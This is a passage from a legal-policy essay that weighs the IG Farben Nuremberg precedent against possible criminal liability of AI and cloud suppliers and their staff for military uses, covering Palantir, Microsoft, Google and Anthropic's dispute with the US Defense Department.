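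Albanese writes that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" Palantir, an American data-analysis company, provided predictive policing technology, infrastructure for building and running military software, and its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which combines live battlefield data for automated decisions. This passage follows her description of Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?, AI systems that the Israeli military uses to draw up lists of targets, but she does not say that Palantir built them.

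Several of the sources she cites for this are Palantir's own product pages and announcements, which show what the company sells but don't establish what Israel bought. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also the standard that International Criminal Court judges apply before issuing an arrest warrant. It can justify an investigation, but a conviction requires far more proof.

Albanese relies on two public events as evidence of the executives' state of mind. In January 2024 Palantir's board met in Tel Aviv "in solidarity" with Israel. In April 2025 its chief executive, Alex Karp, answered an accusation that the company had killed Palestinians in Gaza with the words "mostly terrorists, that's true". She calls both "indicative of executive-level knowledge and purpose" regarding Israel's unlawful use of force. Karp had also told shareholders that he was "exceedingly proud" of the company's support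 for Israel (Consequences: History, *Capital Without Conscience*, 2026).

Karp's answer is evidence that he knew people were dying in operations that Palantir supported. It does not show that he thought the killings were criminal, because he defended them as attacks on legitimate targets. By saying "mostly", he conceded that others died too, but the laws of war do not forbid every attack in which civilians die. Expressing solidarity with a country at war also does not mean wanting its army to commit crimes. The document that damaged Krauch at Nuremberg was much more specific. It recorded his praise for his staff's initiative in procuring concentration camp inmates.

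### The companies' answers and the genocide allegation

Palantir wrote to Albanese on 22 May 2025. She cites the letter as a source on the growth of the company's support for the Israeli military, but gives none of its answers to her accusations. A month earlier, Palantir had sent a statement responding to two press articles that made similar claims to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to respond to allegations.

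In BHRRC's *Palantir response to allegations over its complicity in war crimes* (2025), Palantir denied any role in Lavender or Gospel and said both predated its partnership with the Defence Ministry. It said it assessed human rights risks before taking on customers and designed its software so that human experts make the final decisions. It also objected that genocide was treated as established when the matter was "contested and unadjudicated".

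The denial covers only those two systems. Palantir also said that it was proud to support Israeli defence "in other programs and contexts", which it did not name, so its answer does not rule out what Albanese later alleged.

Microsoft said on 15 May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Google has said Project Nimbus is not aimed at classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. Israel denies committing genocide and says it is defending itself against Hamas, which attacked it on 7 October 2023. Its mission in Geneva called Albanese's report legally groundless and an abuse of her office.

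Palantir was right that no court had decided whether Israel was committing genocide. In January 2024, in a case brought by South Africa, the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take all measures in its power to prevent genocidal acts. In May it ordered a halt to operations that might create conditions intended to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza. Both orders were interim, and the court has not yet ruled on the accusation. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not genocide.

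This does not protect suppliers as much as Palantir's objection suggests. A court trying an executive could decide for itself whether the main crime took place, as the British court in Hamburg did with the gassings. A charge of helping with war crimes would not require a finding of genocide.

Albanese also argues that the orders and warrants put companies on notice, so anyone who continues doing business knows that crimes may be taking place. That is less than knowing that one's own product will assist a crime, but the warnings would make it much harder for a director to plead ignorance, the defence that saved most of Farben's board from conviction over Auschwitz.

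### The US sanctions on Albanese

On 9 July 2025, a week after the report appeared, the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, imposed sanctions on Albanese. He acted under a February 2025 executive order targeting people who directly assist the International Criminal Court in pursuing Americans or Israelis without their countries' consent. His reasons included her call for the court to prosecute American companies and executives. Pahuja and Dao report in *Public-Private Genocide?* that he also objected to her letters to companies, which he said contained "extreme and unfounded accusations".

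The accusations against Albanese went beyond her work on companies. The State Department said that she had "spewed unabashed antisemitism" and expressed support for terrorism, according to FDD's *Court of Appeals Temporarily Reinstates Sanctions on Antisemitic UN Envoy Francesca Albanese* (2026). Ben-David's *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to maintain suspension of US sanctions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Britain joined France and Germany in expressing concern about her conduct and called for an investigation into a series of her comments. These complaints concern her conduct in office and do not affect whether a given contract exists.

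The sanctions forbid Americans to do business with her and prevent her from using major credit cards or making bank transactions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). After the UN refused to let her challenge them, her husband and daughter sued. On 13 May 2026 a district judge in Washington suspended the sanctions because they probably violated her freedom of speech. The judge reasoned that she had substantial ties to the United States, where she had lived, owned a flat and had a daughter with citizenship.

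The government appealed. On 15 June 2026, in *Cali v. Trump*, the D.C. Circuit allowed it to enforce the sanctions during the appeal, with exceptions for her dealings with her family. Two of the three judges wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. The order did not settle whether the sanctions are lawful.

On 23 November 2026 a federal judge in another case narrowed the effect of the sanctions by barring the administration from punishing any American for sharing information with Albanese, the International Criminal Court or three sanctioned Palestinian groups. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued, according to Hurowitz's *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (2026). Albanese herself remains under sanctions.

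### Can a trial of individuals reach the system?

Pahuja and Dao, international lawyers at the University of Melbourne, support Albanese's report but doubt that trials like IG Farben can deal with what she describes. They argue that prosecuting individuals under international criminal law presents them as exceptions and so makes the wider pattern of business look normal. They think prosecuting the company as well would not help, because the harm comes from states and companies working together.

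As evidence they cite colonial rule, including the East India Company's government of Indian territory, which they say lasted more than two centuries. They also cite privatisation under Mussolini and Hitler, which won business support for both regimes. They praise Albanese for looking at the whole relationship between company and state. Under that approach, a supplier could not escape responsibility by disputing whether a particular part was in a particular weapon. They also distrust the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which are voluntary and let companies treat abuses as a risk to manage.

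The Farben case gives Pahuja and Dao's objection considerable support. The judges rejected the prosecutors' picture of industry as a partner of the Nazi state and convicted men over particular deals and particular workers. But requiring proof of particular acts also protects defendants from being punished for belonging to the wrong industry. The Allies dealt with the company's power separately, by seizing Farben's property in 1945 and breaking the company up after the trial. A government that shares Pahuja and Dao's concern could use export controls, procurement rules or break-ups without proving anyone's guilt. Their objection is strongest where the government is the company's partner, since it then has little reason to use those powers.

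New Lines Institute's *Preventing Industrialized Atrocity*, an essay giving its author's own view, argues that as Europe rearms, civilian firms that turn to military production enter a chain of command in which it becomes unclear who can refuse and who is to blame. Its example is France's supply of weapons to the Hutu-led government of Rwanda in the 1990s, for which neither the French state nor any company was held accountable. The essay argues that automation could make the problem worse, and names Palantir and Anduril, an American arms maker, as developers of automated targeting systems that could reduce the human part in a killing to a click of approval. It calls for transparent contracts and enforceable legal standards before any atrocity happens.

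The case for acting early is sound and does not depend on the trial, but the essay's account of the trial is wrong in an important respect. The essay says that the tribunal treated industrial production as a possible form of participation in atrocity, and that the case showed executives can be prosecuted when they know their products enable mass atrocities. The prosecutors argued something like this, but the judges convicted nobody for making or selling a product. The essay also says 24 executives were prosecuted, but that is the number indicted, and one of them was too ill to stand trial.

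### Zyklon B and other comparisons

The tribunal acquitted Farben's executives of the charge concerning Zyklon B, but several of these writers rely on the poison gas. Pahuja and Dao and the New Lines article both introduce Farben as its manufacturer, which suggests that the executives were punished for it.

Albanese is more careful. To show that a commercial contract is no excuse, she cites the British trial of Bruno Tesch in Hamburg, which did end in convictions. Gauld's law journal note, *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* (2025), cites the Tesch trial for the same point, although it places the trial at Nuremberg. The note is about Israel's use of AI to identify and track targets, and about reports that Microsoft and OpenAI made their technology available for it. It also cites the Krupp trial as a precedent, and proposes that national courts prosecute complicity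 in crimes committed abroad, as Sweden has done with the Lundin executives. The Tesch trial is the better precedent for a supplier of AI, because its defendants had sold a product.

Other criticism of technology suppliers does not start from the trial. *Palantir and the rule of law* (Piper, 2025), written for the International Bar Association, examines Palantir's work for NATO and the US immigration enforcement agency as a problem for the rule of law. *The Year US Corporations Used AI to Allegedly Help Commit War Crimes* (Armitage, 2026) discusses American companies in the Iran war. In spring 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 of these companies as military targets, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir. Whether an army may lawfully attack a company's data centre is a separate question from whether the company's directors committed crimes.

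Technology workers have drawn on the history of IBM, whose German subsidiary supplied the Nazi state with punch-card machines for sorting data. In 2018 Amazon employees who opposed the sale of facial recognition to police wrote to their chief executive that IBM's systems had helped Hitler. Punch-card machines are much closer to cloud computing than IG Farben's synthetic rubber is. But the Nuremberg prosecutors never charged IBM's executives, so people who make the comparison have no judgment to cite.

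## Where the comparison holds and fails for companies, executives and workers

The Farben judges convicted men for using forced labour and taking property, whereas critics accuse AI suppliers of giving tools to a government that then commits crimes with them. The trial would be a direct precedent against a technology company that built a data centre with forced labour, or used an occupying army to force a rival to sell. For a supplier, the comparison depends on whether there was a crime, how the supplier contributed to it, what its people knew, whether they acted on their own initiative and whether they could have refused.

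### The crime and the contribution

When Farben's leaders came to trial, the main Nuremberg tribunal had already found that Germany ran a programme of slave labour and murdered prisoners at Auschwitz. Prosecutors of an AI supplier would first have to prove that particular attacks were crimes, which often depends on what officers knew about the people they attacked. They would also have to prove that the supplier's product played a part. Armies keep most of the evidence on both points secret.

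The most concrete admission by a supplier so far concerns surveillance. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A month later Microsoft's president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the Rome Statute does not list it as a crime in itself. A prosecutor would have to connect the recordings to a crime the statute does list, such as persecution or an attack on civilians.

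As a way of contributing to a crime, selling cloud computing looks more like selling Zyklon B than like running the Auschwitz building site. But a gas supplier's contribution ends with the delivery, so what it learns afterwards matters only for later orders. A cloud company runs its customer's work on its own machines every day, so if it learns that the work is part of a crime, it keeps contributing until it switches the service off.

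But some AI is supplied much more like a shipment of goods. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the US Defense Department's systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What a supplier knows

AI makes it harder to prove that a supplier knew what its customer was doing. First, a general-purpose model can translate a menu or an intercepted phone call, so a large contract, like a large order for Zyklon B, is weak evidence of what the customer is doing. Second, customers can keep their use secret. Anthropic could not see what the Defense Department typed into Claude, and its limits on military use existed only in the contract. Microsoft (2025) said that it could not see into the Israeli ministry's government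 cloud, which other companies supplied.

These arrangements can protect executives even if nobody designed them to. Many legal systems partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person has knowledge if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Telling staff to stop looking into reports about one customer might count as deliberate avoidance, though a general promise not to read customers' files probably would not.

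In some ways, AI suppliers leave better evidence than Farben did. It helped the Farben directors at trial that the minutes of their meetings were brief. Microsoft's reviewers found evidence without opening the Israeli ministry's files. They used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which included figures on the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands. A company that charges by use has to record that use, and its support staff often write down what a customer is trying to do.

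Published investigations help prosecutors too. In October 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) published a letter that it and other rights groups had sent to Microsoft, asking the company to suspend business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military. Such a letter puts directors on notice of the allegations, though it does not establish whether they are true. In June 2025 a Microsoft director could reasonably have relied on the company's May review, which had included interviews with dozens of employees. By the end of September a director could no longer reasonably rely on that review where surveillance was concerned.

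Palantir's Alex Karp has written that "no leader should knowingly permit his or her products to be used illegally". Michael Posner, in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct*, objects that obeying the law is not enough and that companies choose their customers. But Karp's rule is close to the knowledge standard, so it is stricter for a seller than the purpose standard.

### Initiative and the freedom to refuse

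Technology companies usually take the initiative by bidding for contracts, advertising to armies and suggesting new uses for their products. Under the Farben majority's test, a defendant who took the initiative cannot rely on the necessity defence, but initiative alone does not make a lawful sale criminal. The prosecution still has to prove that there was a crime and that the defendant knew of it.

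Recent refusals suggest that these companies have some freedom to turn governments down. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Microsoft approved some of the Israeli government's emergency requests and rejected others. On 25 September 2025 it cut off the Israeli unit's access to certain storage and AI services, and Smith wrote that "like every company, we decide what products and services to offer". Microsoft would find it hard to plead necessity after that.

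The withdrawal was partial. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes. In June 2026, after its inquiry, Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026), a Hebrew report for the news site Ynet. The digital rights group EFF said that Google and Amazon had not substantively answered its questions about their work for Israel.

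Anthropic faced worse consequences for refusing. Its terms for the Defense Department prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them too. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

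Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government relied on two supply chain laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

- **California.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and set the measures aside. The government's appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.
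- **Washington.** On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's views on regulation, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

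Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The argument has some merit, but the punishment is very different from the kind the Farben majority considered. Anthropic's evidence was that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it described the harm as financial and noted signs that the publicity had helped Anthropic (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Even Thayer (2026), who criticised Judge Lin's decision, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may "decline its business" with the government.

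A necessity defence would therefore probably fail for an American supplier in a similar position. Farben's managers could plead that they risked a prison camp or death. Losing a contract does not count as duress under the Rome Statute, which requires that a person face a threat of death or serious bodily harm, act reasonably to avoid it, and not intend to cause a greater harm.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to real compulsion, because wilfully disobeying an order under it is punishable by up to a year in prison. A company that did only what such an order required would partly resemble the Farben plant leaders whom the majority acquitted. But the company could challenge the order in court, and the threat of a year in prison is a weak excuse for helping to kill civilians. Suppliers and engineers in a dictatorship may face far worse punishment, so the majority's reasoning applies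 more strongly to them.

### Three people in an invented case

Suppose a firm supplies an army with cloud storage and image recognition. Officers use both to draw up lists of people to kill, knowing that many of those listed are civilians, and soldiers carry out the killings. A court has proof of this and of the part the firm's products played. The chief executive reads credible reports of the killings, asks the army for more work and gets it. A manager adapts the image recognition to choose people for the lists. An engineer maintains the general storage system, which thousands of other customers also use.

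| Test | Chief executive | Manager | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farben majority, with its initiative test | Probably guilty | Guilty if they knew how the army chose people | Not guilty |
| Judge Hebert's view | Guilty | Guilty if they knew | Probably not guilty |
| Knowledge standard | Probably guilty | Guilty if they knew | Probably not guilty |
| Purpose standard | Probably not guilty without further evidence | Possibly guilty | Not guilty |

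These results depend on the assumption that a court would treat supplying a tool as taking part in the crime. The British court in Hamburg took that view, but the Farben judges never did.

The chief executive asked for more work and so could not claim necessity. Prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge, and the Farben majority required strong proof of it. A defence lawyer would say that the army denied the reports and that the executive believed the army. Hebert would have been less willing to accept this from an executive who had read the reports and kept approving the work. Under the purpose standard, the wish for revenue explains the executive's behaviour well enough to create doubt. Prosecutors would need further evidence, such as a sales pitch that offered the product for killing civilians.

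Under the purpose standard, the manager may face more legal risk than the chief executive. Armies can lawfully identify enemy fighters, so a request to recognise people in images need not indicate a crime. But if the manager removed a check that separated fighters from civilians, knowing why the army wanted it gone, a court could infer that the manager meant to help with the crime. Following a superior's instructions would not protect the manager from conviction, just as it did not protect Hans Kugler, the Farben sales director.

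The engineer may have read the same newspaper reports, but knowing that a customer commits crimes is different from knowing that one's own maintenance work helps with them, and storage shared by thousands of customers is a remote form of help. The engineer also cannot approve or stop the contract. Hebert's argument was about directors who could, and the engineer's position is closer to that of Drosihn, the technician acquitted in Hamburg. But an engineer who maintained the army's target database during the killings and had seen what was in it would be in much the same position as the manager under the knowledge standard.

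### Programmers and protesting workers

The American prosecutors at Nuremberg chose to charge only senior people from Farben. The most junior were men like Kugler and the Auschwitz engineer Walter Duerrfeld. Control Council Law No. 10 did not exempt ordinary employees, but the trial did not test how junior an employee could be and still be found guilty.

In *Mind the Gap* (2014), Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack consider whether developers of autonomous weapons can be liable for war crimes. A war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict, and developers usually finish their work before one begins. This objection to liability is weaker for cloud and AI services, because a company may keep adapting and supporting them throughout a war.

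Marta Bo, in *Are Programmers In or Out of Control?* (2024), looks for a causal link between a programmer's work and the later crime. Programmers may escape responsibility for the risks of an autonomous system that are beyond their control, but they can foresee or control other risks. This test suits the manager in the example, who shaped how the system chose people. It is harder to apply to someone who trained a general-purpose model years earlier for no particular customer. Complicity also requires a mental element, so a programmer who could have prevented a crime but had no idea of it may have been careless but was not complicit.

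Workers have lost their jobs after objecting in public. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, and the protest group No Tech for Apartheid later put the total at about 50. By September 2025 Microsoft had fired five people in connection with protests over its work for Israel, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. A year after protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters, organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Workers have also supported another company's refusal. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic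 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Fear of dismissal would not support a necessity defence, but most employees would not need one because they lack the knowledge that complicity requires. The protests matter more for the legal position of executives, because a dated warning from an employee to a named executive could help show what that executive knew. Prosecutors lacked this sort of document against most of Farben's board. Microsoft said it began its first review in response to concerns from employees and the public, and its new reporting channels may produce more such warnings.

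### Harms that nobody intended

The Farben case offers little help with accidents. If a targeting system misidentifies a school bus as a military truck and the soldiers honestly believe it is one, they have not deliberately attacked civilians, so there may be no war crime for the supplier to assist. There may also be no crime to assist when a medical AI system recommends the wrong dose. Victims may have a claim for negligence or a defective product, and a regulator may punish the company, but neither depends on anyone having taken part in a crime.

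An army that keeps using an AI system after learning that it cannot tell civilians from fighters may be launching indiscriminate attacks, and a supplier that knows this and continues to help could be complicit. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely on grounds of reliability, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Defense Department that Claude was not yet dependable enough for that use. A company that gave such a warning and then supplied the model for that use would struggle to argue that the resulting deaths were unforeseeable.
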